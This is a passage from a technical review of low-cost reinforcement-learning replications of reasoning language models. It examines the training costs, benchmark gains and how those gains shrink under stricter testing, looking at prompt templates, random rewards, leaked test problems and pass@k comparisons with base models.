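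Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, failed to learn to reason. *Mini-R1* (2025), a tutorial that repeats the experiment, puts the minimum size at about 1.5 billion parameters, citing Pan's tests. Qwen2.5-0.5B probably had some successes to learn from. Three numbers can be added and subtracted in only seven ways, so even blind guesses will solve some of the easier puzzles. But to learn to search, a model has to succeed at least occasionally by searching. If the small model's successes were all guesses, reinforcement learning would have made guessing more probable.

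*Mini-R1* started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and used GRPO with groups of eight. Training took 450 steps, or about six hours on four H100s. The model learned the required answer format by about step 50. It solved about 25% of puzzles at step 100, 40% at step 200 and 50% at step 450. After about step 200, it stopped discussing the puzzle in sentences and began listing combinations one by one, as a simple program would.

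The reward program checks only the final equation, so a model can earn the reward despite mistakes in its reasoning. In one published success, the task was to make 78 from 39, 16 and 55. The model first tried 55 + 39 − 16, which is correct, but miscalculated the result as 68 and rejected it. Two lines later it tried 55 − 16 + 39, the same sum in a different order, got 78 and earned the reward.

Countdown suits this kind of training unusually well. Three numbers allow at most 192 expressions (six orders, sixteen choices of operations and two ways to place brackets), and four numbers allow at most 7,680, many of them equal in value. The question states the target, so the model can check an answer before submitting it. It can therefore solve any solvable puzzle by trying combinations until one works. A competition problem comes with no list of candidates, and the solver usually can't confirm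 an answer by comparing it with a number in the question. TinyZero shows that a small base model can cheaply pick up a habit of searching and checking when both are easy. It gives no reason to expect the same model to reason well about geometry, or even to search for a proof.

### Ten base models on mathematics

Zeng and colleagues applied nearly the same recipe to ten base models, because most replications had used Qwen2.5 models, which the team suspected were unrepresentative. They trained each model on about 8,000 problems from MATH and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with the difficulty matched to the model. Each model wrote eight attempts per problem. The table gives percentages before and after training for seven of the ten. The AIME figures are averages over 32 attempts per problem, so they vary less than single-attempt scores.

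| Base model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.2 → 75.0 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 → 79.2 | 13.6 → 23.0 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 78.6 → 92.0 | 43.6 → 70.6 | 0.5 → 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.7 → 49.5 | 15.8 → 34.4 | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2 → 91.7 | 64.6 → 78.2 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.5 → 90.2 | 63.6 → 80.2 | 8.6 → 24.0 |
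| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.9 → 95.9 | 68.6 → 82.4 | 4.5 → 27.2 |

Every model improved, but on problems of different difficulty. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B made large gains on word problems and negligible gains on AIME. Only models that already did fairly well on MATH500 made substantial progress on AIME 2024, an exam newer than both sets of training problems. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.3% to 15.6% on that exam. Its MATH500 score of 64.6% before training was a better sign of what a short course of training could bring out than its initial AIME accuracy.

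Part of the improvement comes from giving answers in a usable form. Mistral-Small-24B rose from 20.2% to 45.0% on GPQA Diamond after training on mathematics alone. Blind guessing would score 25%, so the base model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The team gave no reward for format because many base models can't follow a strict format at first and would go unrewarded for correct work. When the team tested a version that subtracted a point for answers outside the required box, Llama-3.1-8B's training went toward meeting the format requirement, and the model never learned to solve the problems.

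The team also used GPT-4o to look for habits such as checking a result or going back after a mistake. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B had these habits before training and changed little. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%, which Zeng and colleagues describe as reflection emerging from scratch. That slightly overstates the result, since reinforcement learning can only reward a check that the model has already written. But when a habit goes from almost never appearing to appearing in half of all responses, it is hard to tell whether training elicited it or taught it.

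Zeng and colleagues argue that training did more than make the base model's existing correct answers more frequent. On AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, an easier competition, the trained Mistral-Small-24B solved 13 to 30 percentage points more problems than the base model when both had up to 128 attempts per problem. This is good evidence of a large change, but 128 attempts are too few to detect rare abilities. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 12% chance of solving it in 128.

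In another experiment, the team fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on ordinary instruction data before the reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model averaged 49.6% over six benchmarks without this fine-tuning, 44.6% with 20 steps of it, and 33.5% with 2,000 steps. Training on short, conventional replies seems to have made the model explore less. A developer who publishes both a base model and an instruct model should run this test on the base model, because testing the instruct model may underestimate what outsiders could achieve.

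According to the project's code page, *simpleRL reason*, training the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models took 15 hours on 16 H100s, or 240 GPU-hours. The 32-billion-parameter models took a day and a half on 64 H100s, or about 2,300 GPU-hours. At $2.75 per GPU-hour, the cost comes to roughly $660 and $6,300, respectively.

### More training on the same base model

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B for much longer, using PPO on 129,000 problems, mostly in mathematics, with some computer-generated reasoning tasks. At each step, the model attempted 128 problems 64 times each. After 1,100 steps, they trained it for another 100 on about 13,000 problems that it had solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts.

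The model reached 48.1% on AIME 2024, 92.2% on MATH500 and 55.5% on GPQA Diamond. Zeng and colleagues had reached 27.2% on AIME 2024 and 82.4% on MATH500 from the same base model. Hu and colleagues didn't train on any multiple-choice questions, yet the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 55.1% to 74.4%, compared with 69.2% for Alibaba's own instruct version. As with LIMO, most of the knowledge behind that improvement was probably already in the weights.

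DeepSeek had also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B and reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. Hu and colleagues stress that they matched this with a tenth of the training steps. But each of their steps used 8,192 attempts, compared with 512 in DeepSeek's main R1-Zero run. If DeepSeek also used 512 per step for Qwen, Hu and colleagues needed more attempts than DeepSeek did. They used about 9.8 million in total, roughly twelve times as many as one of Zeng's runs. They don't report the cost, but at the cost per attempt implied by Zeng's 32-billion-parameter run, it would be very roughly $75,000.

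The method worked much less well on smaller models. The versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters scored 1.0%, 3.5% and 17.9% on AIME 2024. Training on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set soon stopped helping, while larger and more varied sets brought further gains. At about step 680, the 7-billion-parameter model's rewards and response length suddenly began to rise faster, so a developer who stopped a trial run at step 600 would have underestimated how much the model would improve.

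These results make it hard to treat a base model's latent ability as a fixed quantity. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 4.5% on AIME 2024 before training, about 27% after a run costing thousands of dollars, and 48% after one costing perhaps ten times as much. The two teams also used different methods and data, so the extra computing may not explain all of the gap between their scores. Even so, a developer's cheap trial run gives only a lower bound on what a better-funded outsider could reach.

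### Tina: nine dollars, from a distilled model

The lowest price comes from *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025). The team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 2,000 by 2,000 table of weights, LoRA might train a 2,000 by 32 table and a 32 by 2,000 table, then add their product to the original. This requires training 128,000 numbers instead of 4 million. The team used a GRPO-style algorithm on two L40S GPUs, which rented for about $1 an hour each.

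The best model cost $8 to train and $1 to test. It scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, up from 23.3%, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 41.2% to 50.6%. All the experiments in the first version of the paper cost $526.

The AIME score deserves little weight because it comes from one attempt at each of 30 problems, and the team picked the best of several saved versions by their benchmark results. When the team varied only the size of the LoRA addition, AIME scores ranged from 20.0% to 46.7%, while the six-benchmark averages stayed between 47.0% and 48.9%. The rise of about 9 points in the average is more reliable, though picking the best version also inflates it a little.

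Wang and colleagues think that LoRA works so well because the model mainly learns the format of good reasoning and keeps the knowledge it already has. They note that the best versions appear just before the format scores become unstable, while accuracy on the training problems has no such turning point. This fits the view that training brings out an existing ability.

But that ability came from R1, because Tina started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had already trained on R1's reasoning traces. The $9 excludes the cost of that distillation, just as TinyZero's $30 excludes the cost of Alibaba's pretraining. Tina shows that outsiders can cheaply improve a small model that already reasons, which is a much weaker result than making a raw base model reason. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team later improved a distilled 14-billion-parameter model too, and its project page, *Open Reasoner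 Zero*, reports a rise on AIME 2024 from 69.7% to 75.2%.

### Costs, including runs from 2026

The table compares the main runs. Where a team gave only GPU-hours, the dollar figure assumes $2.75 an hour.

| Run | Starting model | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B (raw base) | Under $30 | Learned to search and check in Countdown |
| *Mini-R1* | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | About $65 | Countdown: 25% at step 100, 50% at step 450 |
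| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B (raw base) | About $660 | MATH500: 64.6% → 78.2% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B (raw base) | About $6,300 | MATH500: 68.6% → 82.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (distilled) | $9 | Six-benchmark average: 41.2% → 50.6% |
| Manning, 2026 | 0.6-billion-parameter model (raw base) | Short run | MATH500: 15% → 47% |

The textbook run in the last row is the most credible of the very small replications from 2026. It starts from a raw base model, uses the standard MATH training problems and tests on 500 others. With that many test problems, its gain of 32 points is far too large to be chance. But the checking program rewards an answer only if it is both correct and in the required box, so some of the gain may come from learning to use the box.

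Hardware is no longer much of an obstacle to training small models. *Can A Gamer Train A Mathematical Reasoning Model?* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single gaming GPU. Larger models and longer tasks still cost more. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, GRPO training on tasks that require many actions cost $395 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and $703 for a 7-billion-parameter one. NVIDIA's recipe for a 120-billion-parameter base model, *Nemotron-3-Super GRPO/DAPO Training*, requires at least 20 of the company's data-centre GPUs.

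Another small run shows why a large relative gain can mislead. *Training Math Reasoning Models with GRPO on Lambda Cloud with 2xH100s* (2026) reports that training raised the mathematical accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from about 6% to about 25%, a fourfold improvement. Yet Zeng and colleagues measured 29.6% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general model of the same size, before any reinforcement learning. The two tests may not be equally hard, but a model that Alibaba built for mathematics should not start at 6%. Much of the gain probably came from giving answers in a form that the checking program could read.

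## How much of the reported gain survives stricter tests?

A model can score higher on mathematics tests just by learning to give its answers in a readable format, and other flaws in testing can also inflate gains. In 2025, several groups re-tested cheaply trained reasoning models or repeated the training under stricter conditions. Some of the reported gains held up, while others shrank or disappeared.

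### The noise in a 30-problem exam

If a model scores 50% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 in a single run, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 32% to 68%. This is why the s1 results don't show whether training on 59,000 examples was better than training on 1,000.

Two models that take the same exam can be compared a little more precisely, because both face the same easy and hard problems. s1-32B solved 15 problems and its starting model solved 8. If s1-32B kept all eight and added seven, chance would produce such a one-sided change only about one time in 64. If it gained ten and lost three, the totals would be the same, but chance would produce a change at least that lopsided about one time in 11. We can't tell from the totals which happened. The s1 gain of nearly 9 points on MATH500 is much less likely to be due to chance,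 because with 500 problems it is more than four times its standard error.

Scores also vary between runs of the same model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 runs of each of nine models, with only the random seed changed (the number that sets off the computer's random choices). The higher figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, since independent attempts at a 30-problem exam can't have a standard deviation much above 9 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computer clusters moved them by up to 8. The paper recommends averaging at least ten runs on small exams, which removes most of the noise from random seeds but can't make up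 for having only 30 problems.

The starting score can also depend on the testing procedure. For the same model, the s1 team measured 26.7% and the LIMO team measured 16.5%. The revised LIMO model's 63.3% is a gain of 37 points over the s1 team's baseline and 47 over the LIMO team's.

### What held up in a uniform re-test

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested many published models with the same software and the same type of GPU, using the best sampling settings they could find for each. They averaged ten runs on each AIME exam and three on the larger tests. They tested only models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, which excluded s1-32B and LIMO. They did test s1.1-7B, which the s1 team made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on traces from R1.

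The table shows some of their results, as percentages before and after training. Oat-Zero-7B comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight A100s. Open-RS1 and DeepScaleR are reinforcement-learning runs on the same distilled model as Tina. Minerva is a set of 272 quantitative problems.

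| Starting model | Trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | s1.1-7B | 12.3 → 19.0 | 7.3 → 21.0 | 77.1 → 80.8 | 34.9 → 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 3.3 → 14.0 | 0.0 → 4.3 | 64.6 → 77.9 | 25.7 → 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 | 25.7 → 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 20.7 → 22.7 | 8.7 → 10.7 | 64.3 → 76.9 | 17.3 → 30.1 |
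| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero-7B | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 | 17.3 → 34.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Open-RS1 | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 | 84.9 → 85.1 | 30.5 → 30.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 | 30.5 → 31.0 |

The gains on MATH500 from reinforcement learning on base models held up well when re-tested. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rise in the re-test was nearly identical to the one Zeng and colleagues had reported.

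Some of the reported AIME gains shrank or disappeared on re-testing. Zeng and colleagues had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 8.6% to 24.0% after training. The trained model scored about the same in the re-test, but the starting model scored 20.7%, so most of the reported gain came from a low baseline. Liu and colleagues had reported 43.3% for Oat-Zero-7B from a single run, but it averaged 28.0% over ten runs in the re-test. On AIME 2025, a newer exam, Oat-Zero-7B did no better than its starting model.

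The results for distilled models were weaker still. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR was the only reinforcement-learning run on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model that gave robust gains across the benchmarks. They didn't test Tina, but its reported 20-point rise on AIME 2024 started from a baseline of 23.3%, about 5 points below what they measured for the same model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning generalises better than reinforcement learning. s1.1-7B supports this, since it gained 14 points on AIME 2025, an exam that didn't yet exist when Alibaba trained Qwen2.5. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the fine-tuned models learned from R1's traces, while the models trained by reinforcement learning on a raw base had no teacher. Even without a teacher, Open-Reasoner-Zero gained about 16 points on the same exam.

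### How a prompt can hide ability

Much of the disagreement about baselines comes from templates, the fixed text that a tester puts around a question, for example to mark the user's turn and to ask for the final answer in a box. An instruct model has seen its template many times in training, but a base model may never have seen that template and may not answer in the expected form.

Liu and colleagues tested the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B weights on MATH500 with four kinds of prompt. The model scored 0.0% with the template DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero, 50.6% with Alibaba's own template, 61.6% with four worked examples before the question, and 69.0% with the question alone. They suspect that Alibaba included questions joined directly to their answers in the pretraining data, which would explain why this "base" model answers best without a template.

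Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning with DeepSeek's prompt template, with Alibaba's, and with none. Before training, the model averaged 7.9% over five benchmarks with DeepSeek's template, 24.2% with Alibaba's and 33.1% with none. After training on a suitable set of questions, all three versions reached about 40%. The reported gain could therefore be 32, 16 or 7 points, depending on the template, for about the same final score. They conclude that a mismatched template destroys ability, which reinforcement learning then rebuilds.

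With Alibaba's template, training on GSM8K's grade-school problems gave the best final result, nearly doubling the model's average score. Such problems can hardly have taught the model competition mathematics, so they probably made it more reliable at using methods it already had.

In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most had understated the starting model's accuracy. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. They argue that if better prompts and sampling settings produce the same improvement, the training hasn't added any reasoning ability. Their critique takes many of its corrected baselines from *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu co-wrote, so the two aren't fully independent.

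*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* cites a paper that put Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH500, compared with 64.3% in the re-test. When the critics posted their critique on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that a better test might raise the trained model's score by the same 15 points. The critics agreed that the starting and trained models should be tested in the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained weights. They also pointed to other papers that put the starting model at about 64%. The reader concluded that the papers' evidence was insufficient, a weaker charge than that their results were noise.

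The uniform re-test partly answers the objection. In it, three models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 12 to 15 points above the starting model on MATH500. About half of the apparent gain therefore remains under proper testing.

Even when every model is re-tested the same way, the prompt can be wrong for a particular model. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 3.3% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Zeng and colleagues measured 29.6%. The higher figure is probably closer to what the model can do, because a test can easily miss ability, but a model is unlikely to solve 148 of 500 problems by accident. Hariri and colleagues argue that researchers should treat a score as a measure of the whole system, including the prompt, sampling settings and token limit, not just the weights. A developer who wants to know what a base model can do should therefore try several prompts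 and take the best result.

### Training with random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, the paper with the 49.4% baseline, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones. The table gives the gain on MATH500 from each reward, in percentage points.

| The program rewards | Gain |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
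| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Attempts chosen by a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about mathematics, so if they can produce nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, most of that gain must have come from something the model could already do. On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards each added about 10 points, compared with 15 for correct ones. On AIME 2025, which was newer than any of the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

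Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code and predicting its output, although it had no way to run the code. The model did this in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" gave much of the same benefit without training, raising accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, because Llama lacked this skill. Random rewards also failed to help Llama and OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3.

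Random rewards push each token up as often as down, so it's surprising that they have any consistent effect. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clip function. With a limit of 20% per round, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a ceiling of 0.6. A token with a probability of 0.85 has a ceiling of 1.02, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore limits likely tokens less, and the model drifts towards what it already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a much simpler setting, a choice between two actions with equal average rewards. GRPO raised the probability of whichever action was more likely at the start, while a standard algorithm did not.

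Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They calculate that the clipping bias is too small to teach the model anything, and that clipping mainly makes its output less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and in Alibaba's QwQ. They argue that random rewards do less harm to a strong model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded. But they tested mainly on MATH500, and some of their models were distilled, so the gains may not extend to new problems or raw base models.

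The size of the gain also depends on how the untrained model is prompted. Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 70.8%, but Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the untrained model just by removing the prompt template. Shao and colleagues acknowledged that the starting score was very sensitive to the prompt, and found that even meaningless Latin placeholder text could raise it considerably.

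The June 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* suggested that training brought out useful reasoning learned in pretraining. Shao and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026 and now warn in the abstract that large gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". A plain-language summary of the conference version recommends that researchers use random or wrong rewards as a control, much as a drug trial uses a placebo.

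### Leaked test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the gains arose because Qwen2.5's training data already included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also completed six of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (20%), but none from AIME 2025 or a new collection called LiveMathBench. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed fewer than the Math model, at 21.2% on MATH500 and 13.3% on AIME 2024.

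This is strong evidence that the problems were in the pretraining data, but weaker evidence that the model has memorized the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened problems, but it could have done so by reproducing the missing text and then solving the full problem. Wu and colleagues think worked solutions probably leaked too, because the model's responses to the shortened problems contain coherent reasoning and even working code.

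To rule out memorized answers, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. The answers were long decimals, so the reward gave partial credit for near misses. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the starting model's best result in 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the small gains on five-step problems faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that leaked problems are the main reason random rewards had seemed to work.

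This conclusion may be too strong, because long calculations differ from MATH500 in more ways than being new. They repeat the same few operations many times and leave little room for a better choice of method. A model that improved by switching to code or finishing its answers properly might gain less on them even if it had memorised nothing.

A re-test from autumn 2026 also suggests that leakage isn't the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo 2 on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have memorised. Random rewards did little for versions from the main pretraining stage, but some runs on versions from mid-training improved a great deal.

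In one experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of a model, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training, on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the mid-trained version wrote the attempts, it gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, while the earlier version gained 2.9. When the earlier version wrote them, the mid-trained version gained an average of 4.5 points and the earlier version gained 0.6. The best single run, which used the earlier version's attempts, took the mid-trained version from 13.5% to 80.0%, far more than the 4.5-point average.

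In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the successful runs must have made the model use mathematics it already knew, perhaps by getting it to follow the instruction and finish with an answer in the right form.

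*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers it unresolved whether clipping, leakage or model strength explains the reported gains, partly because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. It also warns that any reward can look useful on a benchmark released before the model.

### Dividing up the gain

The share of the gain due to formatting is known most accurately, because testers can measure it by changing the prompt. Training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 49.4% to 78.5%. Better testing of the untrained model gives 64% to 69%, which accounts for 15 to 20 of the 29 points. The share is smaller wherever the original baseline was sound, as it was for Qwen2.5-7B in Zeng's runs. It is unknown for s1-32B and LIMO, but reported scores for their starting model differ by ten points, which suggests that the share isn't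 trivial.

The share of the gain due to memorised problems is much harder to estimate. Leaked problems can raise the score before training as well as after, so they don't automatically increase the gain. They could plausibly explain why Oat-Zero-7B gained 7 points on AIME 2024 and nothing on AIME 2025, although Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this pattern to overfitting, in which training fits the model too closely to the older exam. Memorisation can't explain the whole gain, because Wu and colleagues found almost no recall of Minerva problems, yet the models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 to 14 points higher on those problems than the best untrained result measured by Liu and colleagues.

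Longer thinking probably matters a good deal for s1 and LIMO, which learned from long traces, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that accuracy drops when testers limit the length of a response, but this may be because the response is cut off before the model reaches its answer. They also found that longer responses were more often wrong, possibly because hard problems take longer. Longer thinking can't explain much of the gain in the Qwen2.5-Math models, because the re-test limited them to 4,096 tokens.

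Longer responses during reinforcement learning may not mean the model is thinking more. Liu and colleagues note that the original GRPO formula divides each attempt's update by the attempt's length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which encourages the model to make its wrong answers longer. When they removed the division, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy held up.

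After these deductions, a real improvement remains, most clearly on new problems. On AIME 2025, Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained without a teacher model, rose from 0.0% to 15.7%, and s1.1-7B, trained with one, rose from 7.3% to 21.0%. These scores are averages over ten runs, so lucky seeds can't explain the gains, but the test has only 30 problems, too few to measure the improvement precisely. The scores are also pass@1, which can't show whether training gave the model new solutions or made it more likely to produce ones it could already reach.

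## Could the base model already solve the problems?

Repeated sampling can test whether training gave a model new solutions. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, the starting model should solve the same problems given enough attempts, so the gap in pass@k should close as k grows. If training added solutions, the trained model should stay ahead at every k.

### Up to 1,024 attempts per problem

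Yue and colleagues compared published reasoning models with the models they were trained from. The mathematics models started from the base versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of these trained models came from Zeng and colleagues, and the others included Oat-Zero-7B. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The team sampled up to 128 answers per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and up to 1,024 on the harder AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

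The trained models led at k = 1. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

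Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics with diagrams, where they mostly started from instruct models. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems, holding back 821 similar ones for testing. The table shows how the percentages changed during a GRPO run.

| Training steps | Held-back problems, pass@1 | Held-back problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
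|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training more than doubled single-attempt accuracy on MATH500, while pass@256 barely changed. On the held-out problems, pass@256 fell by about 5 points, or about 43 problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning and narrows the range of problems a model can solve. The second claim is weaker, because after 150 steps the trained model still had a slightly higher pass@256 on MATH500 than the base model, as did the models the team trained with five other algorithms.

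Less varied output explains part of the narrowing. Training reinforces whichever approach succeeds most often, so approaches that only a few problems need become rarer. When the team raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved a little but remained below the base model's.

Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's traces, scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that a teacher can supply reasoning the student lacked. It also shows that their test can detect an expansion of capability. It doesn't establish whether s1 and LIMO gained new capability, because they were trained on about a thousand examples each, while DeepSeek used about 800,000.

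### Lucky guesses

With 1,024 attempts, guessing becomes a serious problem. Picking whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would hit the answer to a given AIME problem with probability 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%, which is about 19 problems out of 30 on average. Language models don't guess this blindly, but a high pass@1024 on AIME is not by itself evidence of reasoning. Guessing also favours the base model, because its more varied answers cover more possibilities than the same wrong answer repeated, so it could make the curves cross even if the base model reasoned no better.

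Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the AIME problems without writing out any reasoning, and discarded the problems it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. The curves for the remaining 18 problems looked much the same. They then read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and its reasoning was valid at least once for 24 of them. On the filtered AIME set, it had solved seven, and the team judged the reasoning valid for five, invalid for one and unclear for one.

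At least one of these judgements was generous. The team prints two AIME solutions by Qwen2.5-7B as examples of correct reasoning. One problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of a ring, golf clubs, a spade and a bag of sweets. The model used the right equation, but it added the numbers of owners to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then added 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The mistakes cancelled out, giving the correct answer, 73. The method was right, so this was more than a guess, but a strict marker wouldn't accept the solution.

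The programming results are more convincing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck. In a published list covering about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

### Twenty-nine recovered problems

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, then sampled the original model 64 times on each. The original model solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate on them was 23.5% with one attempt and 78% with eight.

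These problems were therefore never far beyond the original model's ability. It was counted as failing them because it got them wrong on a single attempt, in which it always chose the most probable next token. The result is good evidence about what a short training run does on grade-school problems, but little evidence about what it does on problems the starting model almost never solves.

The team also examined a second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Reinforcement learning had mainly strengthened features for arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps. When the team added these features to the untrained model's activity, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after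 real training. Accuracy with format ignored changed much less, so most of the early gain came from presenting answers properly. After another 2,000 training steps, accuracy with format ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues regard this as a modest gain in reasoning, but the 64-sample test used the other model, so it can't show whether the untrained Qwen model could already solve the additional problems.

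### The same accuracy without training

Pass@k credits a model with a correct answer even if nobody could pick it out from the wrong ones. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) avoids this weakness with a method that returns only one answer. The method changes only how the software samples from a base model, and it needs no training or answer key.

A model gives each complete response a probability p, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Karan and Du sample responses in proportion to p^α, with α = 4, so a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's probability distribution over responses, sampling this way should have a similar effect.

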